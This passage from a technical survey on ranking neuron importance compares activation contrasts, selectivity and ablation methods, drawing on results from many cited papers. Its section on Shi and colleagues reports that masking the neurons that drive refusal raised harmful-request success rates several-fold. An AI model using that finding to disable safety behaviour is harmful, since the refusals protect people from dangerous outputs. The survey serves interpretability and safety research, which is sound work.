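The evidence for replacing frequency with magnitude is therefore weaker than the worked example suggests. In the one ReLU model, frequency did about as well as the other scores. This could be because neurons like C are uncommon, or because most neurons that fire more often on code also fire more strongly on it. The experiment may also be too coarse to show a difference. The largest gap can occur at any of fifty points in a run, with anywhere from 2% to nearly all of the neurons deleted, so two scores could rank the top hundred neurons differently and still produce similar gaps. And because deletion sets neurons to zero, it gives scores that measure distance from zero an advantage over the standard deviation.

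### KL divergence

A natural next step is to compare the neuron's whole distribution of activations on the two sets. Pochinkov and Schoots tried the KL divergence,

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = ∫ p(x) · log( p(x) / q(x) ) dx

where p and q are the densities of the neuron's activations on the two sets. They rejected it as a general measure of importance, mainly because it has no direction. A large value means that the distributions differ, but not on which set the neuron is more active.

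Suppose two neurons have bell-shaped activation distributions centred on zero. If the first neuron's activations are spread twice as widely on code as on general text, the divergence of its code distribution from its text distribution is 0.81. If the second neuron's activations are spread one-fifth as widely on code as on text, its divergence is 1.13. A researcher who deleted the neurons with the highest divergence to remove coding ability would delete the second neuron before the first, although the second is mostly active on general text.

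The divergence also takes a lot of computation and is hard to estimate from samples when a distribution has an irregular shape, such as the two separate peaks of some attention neurons. Like the divergence, the overlap measure used for language neurons in the previous section doesn't show whether a neuron's activation is unusually high or unusually low. This matters less there because the test replaces the neuron's value with its average in other languages, which, unlike setting it to zero, is sensible in either case.

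### Critical neurons

Pochinkov and Schoots also used their method to make models produce less toxic text. Online comments rated toxic were the task set, and civil comments were the reference set. In Llama-2-7B, they deleted 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons in one step. The share of toxic outputs fell from 1.5% to zero, while accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%.

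After a second pruning step of the same size, MMLU accuracy fell to 0%, well below chance, and perplexity rose from about 8 to more than 100,000. Deleting attention neurons alone never had this effect, so they concluded that the pruning had removed some "critical neurons" in the feed-forward layers. They suspect that these neurons have very large activations that interact with layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each block. If one neuron contributes much of the stream's norm, deleting it changes the scale of everything else.

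The ratio does not prevent this. When ε is small, a neuron with an average activation of 300 on toxic comments and 100 on civil ones scores nearly the same as a neuron with 0.3 and 0.1, though probably only the weaker one can be removed without much harm to the model. A researcher could guard against this by exempting any neuron whose raw magnitude on the reference set is extreme.

The share of toxic outputs stayed at zero when the model collapsed, because garbled text rarely crosses the toxicity threshold. Only the tests of general ability showed that the model had stopped working.

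### Adding several scores together

If no single statistic wins everywhere, one could add them up. Liu and colleagues do this to make models that handle both images and text forget particular people. They adapt all four scores to measure how differently a neuron responds to the same kind of profile with and without an image. Their version of mean absolute activation, for example, is

|Z_multi − Z_text| / (Z_multi + Z_text + ε)

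where Z_multi and Z_text are the neuron's mean absolute activations on inputs with an image and on inputs with text only. The frequency and RMS terms have a similar form. The fourth term is based on the sum of the variances in the two formats. They add the four terms with equal weight, divide the total on the profiles to be forgotten by the total on the profiles to be kept, and delete the neurons with the highest ratios.

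On LLaVA-1.5-7B, with 5% of the fictitious profiles to be forgotten, deleting 2% of the neurons lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about those profiles from 51.7% to 41.3%. Accuracy on the remaining profiles fell only from 46.1% to 43.4%. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the unwanted profiles, left accuracy at 44.4% on those profiles and 39.1% on the rest, so pruning did better on both. Deleting 10% of the neurons was much less selective, lowering accuracy to 32.4% on the unwanted profiles and 37.3% on the rest.

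Liu and colleagues compare the method with other unlearning methods and vary how many neurons to delete. They do not test the four terms separately or compare the result with random deletion, so the experiments can't show which terms contribute or whether the sum beats mean absolute activation alone.

The formulas give some reason for doubt. The magnitude, frequency and RMS terms all lie between 0 and 1, but the variance term has no upper limit, so it will dominate the sum for neurons with large activations despite the equal weights. A neuron that responds equally strongly to a person's profile with and without a picture gets zero on the three bounded terms, even though it might hold the information that should be removed from both.

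### Shifting activations instead of deleting neurons

The methods above all delete whole neurons. Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, object that this removes everything a neuron does. They looked at two neurons in Gemma-2b-it, a small model from Google, while it worked on programming and school mathematics. Both neurons responded strongly to programming keywords and operators, but also had positive inputs on numbers. Deleting them to remove programming would therefore probably damage arithmetic too.

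Their alternative, Neuron Adjust, works on the pre-activation, the number that enters the activation function (in gated layers, the input to the gate). They rank neurons by μ_f − μ_r, the mean pre-activation on the skill to be forgotten minus the mean on the skill to be kept, and select between 0.5% and 3% of them. For each selected neuron they fit a normal distribution to each of the two sets. Whenever the neuron then has a value v that is more likely under the distribution for the unwanted skill, they usually replace it with

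v′ = μ_r − σ_r · (v − μ_f) / σ_f

where σ_f and σ_r are the standard deviations. The probability of replacement is p_f / (p_f + p_r), with p_f and p_r as the likelihoods of v under the two distributions. A value one standard deviation above the mean for the unwanted skill becomes a value one standard deviation below the mean for the other skill. Values that look typical of the skill to be kept are left alone.

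A score based on pre-activations can detect differences below zero that a count of positive values would miss. Because it is a difference of means, it also favours neurons with a large absolute shift, unlike the ratio. But it ignores output weights, and it treats a shift from −6 to −4 the same as one from 1 to 3, even though the first barely changes the neuron's output.

Li and colleagues used Pochinkov and Schoots's pruning as their baseline. They judge that pruning removes skills well but fails to preserve the model's overall ability, and that Neuron Adjust partially preserves it. Since Neuron Adjust differs from pruning in both how it ranks neurons and how it alters them, an advantage over pruning would not show that the difference in means is the better score. One could test this by deleting the neurons that the difference in means selects, or by shifting the neurons that the magnitude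 ratio selects.

### Output weights in practice

In *SEAP*, Liang, Wang and colleagues compare two pruning scores that include output weights. They prune a model differently for each type of task, keeping the neurons that score highly on that task. One score is the variance of the activation times the squared length of the weight vector, σ²·‖v‖². This equals the average squared change in the layer's output when the neuron's activation is replaced with its mean. The other score is the activation's mean square, or "energy", times the sum of the absolute weights. On LLaMA2, the two scores gave almost the same average accuracy across nine multiple-choice benchmarks.

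| Share pruned | 7B, variance score | 7B, energy score | 13B, variance score | 13B, energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 59.4% | 61.9% | 61.9% |
| 20% | 58.5% | 57.9% | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| 30% | 55.6% | 55.7% | 57.8% | 57.1% |
| 50% | 47.0% | 46.7% | 50.3% | 50.0% |

The largest difference, 0.7 points for the 13B model at 30%, comes almost entirely from one mathematics benchmark on which the pruned model did better than the original. Differences this small don't justify preferring either score.

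The choice of inputs mattered far more. Liang and colleagues also ran an existing pruning method that uses the same variance score but relies on general data. With the same distribution of pruning across layers, it averaged 54.5% on the 7B model at 20% pruning, compared with 58.5% for the task-specific version. At 50% pruning, the averages were 38.9% and 47.0%. Researchers looking for task neurons may therefore gain more from choosing the task set well than from refining the formula.

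Liang and colleagues delete low-ranked neurons to preserve an ability, so their results, like the early experiments on image networks, provide little evidence about high-ranked ones. Both scores also include the output weights, so comparing them cannot show whether including those weights helps.

### Activation times output norm against gradients

In *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue explicitly for scoring a neuron by the product ‖z̄·v‖, the length of its value weight times the absolute value of its average activation. They use this score to find the neurons that lead a model to refuse harmful requests. In each layer, they take the top 3% of neurons on harmful requests and remove any that are also in the top 3% on harmless ones.

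They argue against using activation alone because it measures how strongly a neuron responds but not how much it influences what follows. The norm alone has the opposite defect, since a neuron with large output weights may never be active. They give three reasons for preferring the product to gradient-based scores, which estimate how the output metric would change if the neuron's activation changed: it does not depend on a particular loss or target response; it avoids gradients, which can be noisy and unstable; and it allows consistent comparisons across languages, types of input and datasets.

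Masking the selected neurons in Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model for images and text, raised the success rate of harmful requests from 30.7% to 51.2% when the harm was mainly in the image, and from 19.6% to 58.4% when it was mainly in the text. Masking random neurons from the same layers gave rates of 26.1% and 20.7%, respectively. Accuracy on multilingual math problems rose slightly with either mask, from 67.7% to 69.2%, so the damage was fairly specific to safety.

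Selecting neurons by set difference probably contributed to this result. It excludes neurons that respond very strongly to both kinds of request, which gives some protection against deleting critical neurons. A ratio would not necessarily exclude them. However, the harmful requests came with an instruction telling the model to refuse, so some of the selected neurons may respond to that instruction rather than to the harm in the request.

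Shi and colleagues did not run the same test with neurons chosen by activation alone or by gradients. Beating a random set is weak evidence for their score, since almost any score that picks strongly responding neurons should do so. Their fine-tuning experiment also doesn't show whether their score is better than those alternatives. Training only the selected neurons reduced the success rate on image-based requests to 6.2%, but training an equal number of random ones reduced it to 7.7%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on which neurons were trained.

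Of the three points, independence from a target response is the most convincing. A model can refuse in many words and languages, and a researcher who needs a gradient must first decide which of them the output metric should reward. But this independence is also the product's main weakness. The product measures how far a neuron moves the residual stream, but not in which direction. Two neurons with equal activations and equally long value weights get the same score, even if one pushes the model towards refusing and the other towards answering in French. A gradient-based score can distinguish them because it depends on how the movement affects the chosen metric.

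Shi and colleagues give no measurements to support the claim about noise. Gradients do have their own failures, but a stable score can still rank the wrong neurons first. The mean absolute activation, or any other score that needs only a forward run of the model, would also allow consistent comparison across datasets.

Their formula averages the activations before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative activations cancel. A neuron with an activation of 3 on half the inputs and −3 on the other half scores zero, although it moves the residual stream by 3‖v‖ every time. In gated models, where activations are negative about as often as they are positive, this could give important neurons low scores. Averaging |z| instead would fix this without extra computation, and the score would then be the average distance the neuron moves the stream.

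## Selectivity for a task versus effect on it

A neuron is selective for a task if it responds more to that task's inputs than to other inputs. Contrast scores computed from activations measure selectivity. Researchers who use these scores to find task neurons infer that the task depends on the neurons that are selective for it. This inference can fail in three ways. The selectivity may come from surface differences between the two sets of text rather than from anything the model has learned. The neuron may respond selectively without affecting the output. Or it may affect the output on other tasks as much as on this one.

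### Class-selective units in image classifiers

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared how selective a unit is with how much damage its removal does. Their selectivity index is

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class it responds to most, and μ_rest is its mean activation on all other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. If the two "classes" are a task set and a reference set, and the neuron prefers the task, the index equals (r − 1)/(r + 1), where r is the ratio of the two means. It therefore ranks neurons in the same order as the ratio does. In the worked example it is 0.96 for C, 0.8 for B, 0.33 for D and E, and 0 for A.

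Morcos and colleagues set one unit at a time to zero in three trained ReLU networks and measured the damage as the rise in loss on test images. A unit was a single neuron or, in a convolutional network, a whole channel. In a small network for handwritten digits, the Spearman rank correlation between selectivity and damage, which can range from −1 to 1, was 0.095. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to do less damage. In a network for ImageNet, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones. They concluded that selectivity is a poor predictor of importance.

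But they measured damage over all classes together. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a network that could no longer recognise one of them would lose only about 0.1 percentage points of overall accuracy. Finding the neurons behind a particular ability requires measuring the effect on that ability. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation*, cite two experiments by others that looked at single classes. In one, zeroing the ten units in a layer that were most informative about a class cut the probability of detecting that class by more than 40% on average. In the other, zeroing four of the 512 channels in a late layer of VGG-16 lowered the detection of ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%.

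### Ranking neurons within a layer

Amjad and colleagues also tested the original claim about overall performance. They trained small fully connected networks on images of digits, clothing and the CIFAR-10 objects, and scored each neuron in several ways. One score was the mutual information between the neuron's state and the class, which measures how much knowing the state helps in guessing the class. Another was the largest KL divergence between the state's distribution on one class and its distribution over all classes. For ReLU networks, they reduced the state to active or inactive. Both scores therefore depend only on how often the neuron fires on each class, so the experiment tests frequency contrasts.

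They removed many neurons at once, in order of score, because removing one neuron from a redundant network often changes little. When they ranked the neurons of both hidden layers together, their results were similar to those of Morcos and colleagues. Removing the neurons that carried the least information about the class did at least as much damage as removing random ones, and in some networks far more.

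Ranking the neurons within one layer gave a different result. One ReLU digit network, trained with dropout, had 100 neurons in its first hidden layer. Compared with zeroing 80 of them at random, accuracy was 21.9 points higher after zeroing the 80 with the lowest mutual information and 47.4 points lower after zeroing the 80 with the highest.

Amjad and colleagues attribute the conflict to Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within each group disappears or reverses in the pooled data. Suppose two first-layer neurons have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing each one does damage of 5 and 6 respectively, while two second-layer neurons have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8 and damage of 1 and 2. Within each layer, removing the more selective neuron does more damage, but across all four neurons the correlation between selectivity and damage is negative. The real networks followed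 this pattern. First-layer neurons responded to general patterns that the second layer depended on, so they had low selectivity and removing them did great damage. Second-layer neurons were selective but largely redundant.

This explanation doesn't fully account for the earlier result. Morcos and colleagues also calculated the correlation layer by layer, and in the CIFAR-10 network it was negative in the early layers and absent in the later ones. Their convolutional networks used batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training. Batch normalisation may be part of the reason, because Amjad and colleagues found no clear relation in networks trained with it and dropout. They also found that the relation was weak in networks with sigmoid activations and missing in the second layer of the digit networks. In the first layer of a very small network trained with dropout,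 removing the selective neurons did less harm than removing random ones.

In one layer of a CIFAR-10 network, more than half of the neurons never changed state, so all the scores gave them zero, yet removing them lowered accuracy. Amjad and colleagues infer that these neurons were always active and that the information was carried by the strength of their activations, which the single bit doesn't record.

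These were small image classifiers, but ranking neurons from different layers together could easily cause the same problem in language models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of positive gate outputs differs widely between layers, so a single ranking over the whole model may mostly reflect which layer each neuron is in. Shilov et al. and Shi et al. avoided this by selecting the top neurons within each layer.

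Ablation cannot show whether a network needed to develop selective neurons, as *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out. Researchers can test this by adding a penalty for selectivity to the training loss. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), such experiments show that networks don't need to learn class selectivity and sometimes do better without it. However, a network that could have learned the task without selective neurons may still depend on the ones it has. This dependence can also change during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that ablating class-selective neurons does more damage in early epochs than in later ones.

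### Subject neurons in transformers

*Modularity in Transformers* (2024) tested whether removing neurons selective for a subject damages accuracy on that subject in particular. It selected neurons by contrasting activation magnitudes, for various subjects in the language model Mistral 7B and for image classes in a vision transformer. The selected sets averaged 3.4% of the neurons in Mistral and 12.5% in the vision transformer. The experiment then removed each subject's set and measured accuracy on all the subjects.

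The paper says to select the neurons with the highest scores, but its printed formula has the reference set in the numerator and the task set in the denominator. This would select the neurons that respond least to the subject compared with other text. The printed order is probably a mistake, because Pochinkov and Schoots, whose method the paper follows, put the task set in the numerator. Their version is the better one to reuse.

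Removing one subject's neurons often also harmed performance on related subjects. Removing the neurons selected for PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical papers, reduced accuracy on professional medicine to 65% of its original level. This is consistent with those neurons being useful for medical text in general.

Other results fit less well with the idea of subject neurons. Removing the neurons selected for EuroParl, the proceedings of the European Parliament, reduced accuracy on EuroParl to 78% of its original level. Removing the neurons selected for PhilPapers, a collection of philosophy papers, reduced EuroParl accuracy to 44%, a loss more than twice as large.

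There are several possible explanations. The sets differed in size, and removing more neurons usually does more harm. The PhilPapers set may have contained a few of the "critical neurons" that Pochinkov and Schoots suspected in Llama-2, whose removal disrupts almost everything. Or some neurons may respond strongly to both PhilPapers and EuroParl but weakly to the reference set. A contrast score compares a subject only with the reference set, so it would select these neurons for PhilPapers even though the model also uses them for EuroParl. Removing random sets of the same size would test the first explanation, and adding the other subjects to the reference set would test the third.

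### Selectivity without training

*Modularity in Transformers* also examined how much the sets of neurons selected for different subjects overlap. The pattern of overlap partly persisted in randomly initialised models, which have no ability in any subject. Random weights still turn similar inputs into similar activations, so two subjects that share many words will tend to activate the same neurons.

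Selectivity for medicine, or overlap between the neurons for biology and medicine, is evidence that the model has learned to specialise only to the extent that it is greater in the trained model than in the untrained one. Even if the two models don't differ, the selected neurons may still be important in the trained model, because training may build an ability on neurons that happened to respond to the right inputs from the start. Testing this requires ablating them in the trained model.

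Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) ran a similar control in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* and got the opposite outcome. They defined 576 yes-or-no problems, such as telling two senses of a word apart or telling true facts from altered ones, and measured how well each neuron's highest activation in a text predicted the answer. For each problem, they took the most predictive 1% of neurons in each layer of two pre-trained models, T5 and Switch Transformer. These sets overlapped much more for problems of the same kind than for problems of different kinds. In randomly initialised versions of the models, all the average overlaps were around 0.01, the value expected from drawing 1% of the neurons at random each time.

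The two papers use different models and scores, but the choice of inputs probably explains much of the disagreement. Philosophy papers and parliamentary debates differ in vocabulary, and even an untrained network reflects that difference. Sentences that use different senses of a word share at least that word, and a true fact differs from an altered one in a single name, so surface differences do less to distinguish these inputs. A researcher can therefore make a contrast score more informative by choosing a reference set that resembles the task set in everything except the task.

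### Features that detect and features that act

Even if selectivity reflects something the model has learned, the output may not depend on it. The clearest measurements of this gap are of sparse autoencoder features, not neurons. Like a neuron, a feature has an activation and a fixed direction in which it moves the residual stream. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) multiply that direction by the model's output vocabulary matrix to list the 20 tokens the feature should promote most. They then compute two scores.

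- The input score takes the texts on which the feature is most active and finds the token with the highest activation in each. The score is the share of these tokens that are on the list.
- The output score measures what happens when one strongly amplifies the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience,". It is the rise in the probability of the best-placed token from the list, weighted by that token's rank.

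In a sample of 100 features from every layer of two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern was reversed, and in between both scores were low. Few features scored high on both. One feature in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 for forms of the word "primary" but an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect on the topic, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word were "primary".

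A feature can be selective and still have a low input score. The score is high only if the tokens that activate a feature are also the ones it promotes, so a late-layer feature that fires reliably before the word "hair" and promotes that word would score near zero. The experiment shows that the features that detect a word are mostly not the ones that produce it, and that a feature's top-activating tokens are a poor guide to its effect on the output.

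Amplifying features worked better when they were selected by effect. Arad and colleagues amplified each feature while the model wrote up to 20 tokens and counted how many of those tokens came from the feature's list. The average was between 0.5 and 0.6 for all features, and between 1.1 and 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Random subsets of the same size showed no significant improvement. Depth accounts for part of the gain, since using only features from later layers raised the average to about 0.8. Filtering by output score also helped within those layers.

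This test favours the output score because both rely on the same list of tokens. AxBench is a more independent benchmark, which grades whether a text contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. Arad and colleagues report an improvement of two to three times on it over results published earlier by others, but the gain over their own unfiltered features is smaller. In layer 20 of the larger model, the unfiltered features scored 0.293 and the filtered ones 0.546, a gain of 1.9 times. In layer 31 the scores were 0.387 and 0.470, a gain of 1.2 times. The filtered average also leaves out concepts whose features failed the filter, which makes the task easier.

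Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) combined the two kinds of score in *Look Before You Steer*. They ranked features by the difference in activation frequency between safety-related prompts and neutral text, kept the top 300, and discarded those that failed to shift the output by more than 0.01 when amplified. All 300 passed in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 113 did in Qwen3-8B and only 75 in one layer of the larger Gemma-2 model. About 40% of Arad and colleagues' randomly sampled features had an output score above 0.01. The comparison is rough because the models, layers and details of the check differ, but it gives no sign that ranking features by frequency difference reliably finds ones that affect the output. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise finds, across several steering methods and tasks, that picking the features with the highest statistical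 scores is not the best way to select them.

These results may not carry over directly to neurons. They also come from amplifying features, often to levels the model never reaches by itself. A feature that can change the output when amplified isn't necessarily one the model needs.

### Ratio, difference and entropy

Whichever importance measure researchers use, they must also choose how to compare its values on the task set and the reference set. Suppose a neuron's importance is T on the task set and R on the reference set, and let p = T / (T + R) be the task's share. Without ε, the ratio T/R is p / (1 − p). Morcos and colleagues' index, applied to the two sets, is 2p − 1 for a neuron that prefers the task. The entropy is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). All three depend only on p, so they don't measure how large T and R are.

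Entropy also doesn't show which set a neuron is important for. A neuron with an importance of 0.02 on the task and 1.0 on the reference set has the same entropy as C, which has these values reversed. LAPE's threshold on firing probability deals with both problems. Entropy is more useful with many sets, where it can identify neurons whose importance is concentrated on any one of them.

The difference T − R takes activation size into account, but it can give size too much weight. A neuron with a mean activation of 300 on the task and 290 on other text has a difference of 10, ten times that of C, although its mean activation is nearly the same on both.

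In the ratio T / (R + ε), the constant ε prevents division by zero and also affects the ranking. When R is much larger than ε, the score is close to T/R. When R is much smaller than ε, the score is close to T/ε, so the ranking depends only on T. The table shows the ratios of mean absolute activations for different values of ε.

| Neuron | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (rare and decisive) | 50 | 8.3 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
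| B (frequent and weak) | 9.0 | 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| D and E (duplicates) | 2.0 each | 1.7 each | 0.75 each | 0.11 each |
| A (always on) | 1.0 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.23 |

With ε = 0.1, B ranks below the duplicates, which is an improvement. With ε = 1, A ties with them, and with ε = 10, A ranks first, as it would without any reference set. A good ε is therefore roughly the smallest importance the researcher considers worth noticing. The right value depends on the units, so one that works for firing frequencies, which lie between 0 and 1, may be far too small or too large for activation magnitudes.

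### Contrasting effects instead of activations

A contrast can also compare effects. In the worked example, a neuron's effect is the average drop in the output metric from setting that neuron to zero.

| Neuron | Effect on task | Effect on reference | Difference | Ratio with ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (rare and decisive) | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 33 |
| B (frequent and weak) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 4.5 |
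| A (always on) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.97 |
| D and E (duplicates) | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |

Scoring by the difference in effect between the two sets removes A, which affects both equally, and keeps C. B scores less than a tenth as high as C. D and E score zero because each compensates for the loss of the other.

The ratio is less useful here. Each of A, B and C affects the metric in proportion to its activation, so dividing one effect by the other cancels the constant of proportionality. Without ε, the ratios for these three neurons are 1, 9 and 50, the same as for mean absolute activation. Taking a ratio of effects can therefore discard most of the information that ablation added. The difference keeps that information, and it no longer has the scale problem it had for activations, because all effects are in units of the output metric.

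The task may still depend on a neuron whose difference is zero. Removing A lowers the metric on the task prompts by 0.3, more than three times as much as removing B. The contrast excludes A only because removing it lowers the metric on other prompts just as much.

The comparison also assumes that a change of 0.3 means the same on both sets. But removing A lowers the metric's average by 12% on the task prompts and 32% on the reference prompts, so in percentage terms A would count as more important to the reference set than to the task. The problem is worse when the two sets need different metrics, for example a logit difference for a grammar task and prediction loss for general text, because the changes must be converted to a common scale before they can be subtracted.

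## Ablation effects as a score

The ablation score of a neuron is the average drop in the output metric when a researcher replaces the neuron's activation. For a task set D, it is

I_abl(D, n) = (1/#D) · Σ [ m(d) − m(d; z = a) ]

where m(d) is the metric on input d with the model intact, and m(d; z = a) is the metric on the same input after setting neuron n's activation to a. A positive score means that the neuron helps the model reach the right answer, and a negative score means that it gets in the way.

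An ablation score directly measures how much the model's output depends on a neuron. Running the model with the neuron ablated accounts for the neuron's output weights and for what later layers do with its contribution, so a researcher doesn't have to guess at either. The method requires an output metric, which usually means having a right answer for each prompt, and a separate run of the model for every neuron.

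### The relevance of a unit

The score dates from the late 1980s, when Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, defined a unit's "relevance" as the network's error without the unit minus its error with the unit. They wanted to trim small networks by removing the least relevant units. They considered judging units by their outgoing weights instead, but noted several problems. The effects of large weights can cancel out. The units that receive the signal may be saturated, so that more input hardly changes them, or may have weak outgoing connections themselves. And if a unit's activity is nearly constant, a fixed bias in the next layer could replace it.

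One simulation shows that an input can be associated with the right answer without the network depending on it. The network had four inputs, whose correlations with the right answer were 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, and it needed only the first. Training still gave the inputs average weights of 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01, in the same order as the correlations. The relevance of the first input was 5.36, while the relevance of the others was close to zero, even though the second had a sizeable weight.

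In another simulation, one hidden unit handled a general rule and a second handled a single exception. The rule alone gave the right output for 15 of the 16 possible inputs. Average relevance, which uses a derivative to estimate the effect of removing a unit, was 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. So an ablation score still depends on how often a neuron makes a difference, though not on how often it is active. A researcher who cares about rare cases should also look at each neuron's largest effect on any single input.

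### Limits of a single average

Positive and negative effects on different prompts can cancel in the average, just as signed activations can. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, avoid this by measuring the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the altered model's. KL divergence is never negative, so the effects can't cancel, but it doesn't show whether ablating the neuron made the predictions better or worse.

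Removing a neuron can also have a large effect that isn't specific to the task. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes a few "keystone" neurons whose removal makes a language model collapse completely. Removing the same number of neurons with large weights degraded performance without causing a collapse. Swapping each keystone neuron for a random one from the same layer and module also made the model collapse, so setting activations to zero was not the cause. An ablation score computed on a single task would rank these neurons near the top, whichever task was used.

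A score of zero can mean that the neuron contributes nothing or that another neuron compensates when it is ablated, as D and E do for each other in the worked example.

### What to put in the neuron's place

A transformer neuron has no built-in "off" value, so every ablation has to replace its activation with some other number. Li and Janson divide the harm this can do into "deletion", the loss of information the model needed, and "spoofing", the insertion of misleading information. Only deletion reflects the component's importance.

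Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs and two labels, in which one component determines the answer. If the model lost that component's information, it should give each label a probability of 0.5, which is a loss of 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong label, so the loss is infinite.

The common replacement values make different assumptions about what counts as neutral:

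- Zero ablation assumes that zero means "nothing to report". This is natural for a ReLU neuron that is usually off, but Li and Subramani point out that in general zero is an arbitrary value to the model.
- Mean ablation assumes that the neuron's average conveys nothing about the particular input. If a neuron is at 0 on half the inputs and at 10 on the rest, its average of 5 is a value that later layers have never received from it.
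- Peak ablation uses the neuron's most common value, on the assumption that this is its resting state.
- Resampling uses the neuron's value on another input. The value is realistic, but it may describe the wrong input.
- Optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions.

A variant of resampling takes the replacement value from a matched input that differs only in the detail under study, such as the same sentence with different names. This counterfactual ablation limits spoofing because most of the sentence still fits the inserted value. But researchers have to construct suitable pairs for each task, which may be impossible for broad abilities. The inserted value can also carry useful information about the original input.

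Training with dropout can make zero a neutral value, because neurons are often set to zero during training and the model learns to work without them. Li and Janson therefore consider zero ablation accurate for such models. They add that dropout encourages redundancy, which makes the effects of ablating individual neurons smaller and less informative.

### Replacement values on the five neurons

In the worked example, the choice of replacement changes the scores considerably.

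| Neuron | Zero | Most common task value | Task mean | Reference mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (always on) | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (frequent and weak) | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.08 |
| C (rare and decisive) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.98 |
| D and E (duplicates) | 0 each | −0.8 each | −0.48 each | −0.24 each |

Mean ablation gives A a score of 0 because A's activation is the same on every prompt. The signed score is also 0 for B and C. C's activation falls from 5.0 to 1.0 on two prompts and rises from 0 to 1.0 on eight, so the changes cancel. The signed score is 0 for any neuron that affects the metric linearly when the mean is taken over the task set. Averaging the absolute changes instead gives 1.6 for C, 0.018 for B and 0 for A.

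Using the mean over the reference set is another way to avoid the cancellation. The scores of A, B and C then equal the differences between their zero-ablation effects on the two sets. This replacement also detects a neuron that is always on during the task and always off elsewhere, which both the task mean and the standard deviation would miss.

Neurons D and E show spoofing. Replacing D with its task mean of 1.2 has no effect on the six prompts where E is active. On the other four prompts, both neurons should be inactive, and the inserted 1.2 raises the metric. The resulting score of −0.48 suggests that D was suppressing the answer, although D never does so in the intact model.

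Optimal ablation avoids this. If the loss is the squared change in the metric, the best constants are 3.0 for A, 0.18 for B, 1.0 for C and 0 for D. The root mean square changes are then 0, 0.03, 2.0 and 0.

### The peak-ablation experiments

Pochinkov and colleagues proposed peak ablation for attention neurons, some of which have resting values far from zero. They sort a neuron's activations into narrow bins and replace its activation with the midpoint of the fullest bin. In their working model, ablation removes information and also adds noise, which grows as the replacement value gets further from the neuron's resting value. This resembles the distinction between deletion and spoofing.

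To compare replacements, they ablated randomly chosen pre-out attention neurons in steps of 10%, repeating this with three random selections. Each method removed the same neurons, so they took the method with the smallest loss in performance to have added the least noise. With half of the attention neurons ablated, the accuracy of the models' top prediction was as follows.

| Replacement | OPT-1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa | Vision transformer |
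|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 55.1% | 60.1% | 73.0% | 80.3% |
| Most common value | 44.5% | 51.3% | 52.6% | 47.7% |
| Mean | 42.4% | 49.7% | 51.1% | 48.7% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Resampled (best variant) | 29.9% | 27.0% | 24.8% | 39.3% |

Peak ablation did best in the three text models, but it beat mean ablation by only one to two points. That lead was larger than the variation between random selections in Mistral and about the same size in OPT. In the vision transformer, the three constants (zero, mean and peak) were indistinguishable. With 90% of the neurons ablated in RoBERTa, the order was reversed, and accuracy was 11.2% with zero, 10.5% with the mean and 6.4% with the peak.

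Resampling did much worse, but the test was unusually harsh because the replacement values came from random characters, random tokens, machine-generated text or random pixels rather than from other natural inputs.

Peak ablation is probably less useful for feed-forward neurons. A ReLU neuron that is usually off most often outputs exactly zero, so peak ablation and zero ablation are the same for that neuron. The experiment also removed random neurons in bulk, so it measures the harm each replacement adds, not whether one replacement ranks individual neurons better than another.

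### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson argue that a component's importance should be measured by the best performance the model could have had without it. To find this, they replace the component's output with a constant. They start the constant at the component's mean output and adjust it by gradient descent until the altered model's predictions are as close as possible to the original ones.

No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average than the optimal constant. A random replacement is a random choice among constants, so its average damage can't be lower than the damage from the best one. If zero or resampling does more damage than the optimal constant, the excess must therefore come from spoofing. The mean is the best constant when the output depends linearly on the component and the loss is squared distance, but it can be arbitrarily bad in a strongly nonlinear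 model.

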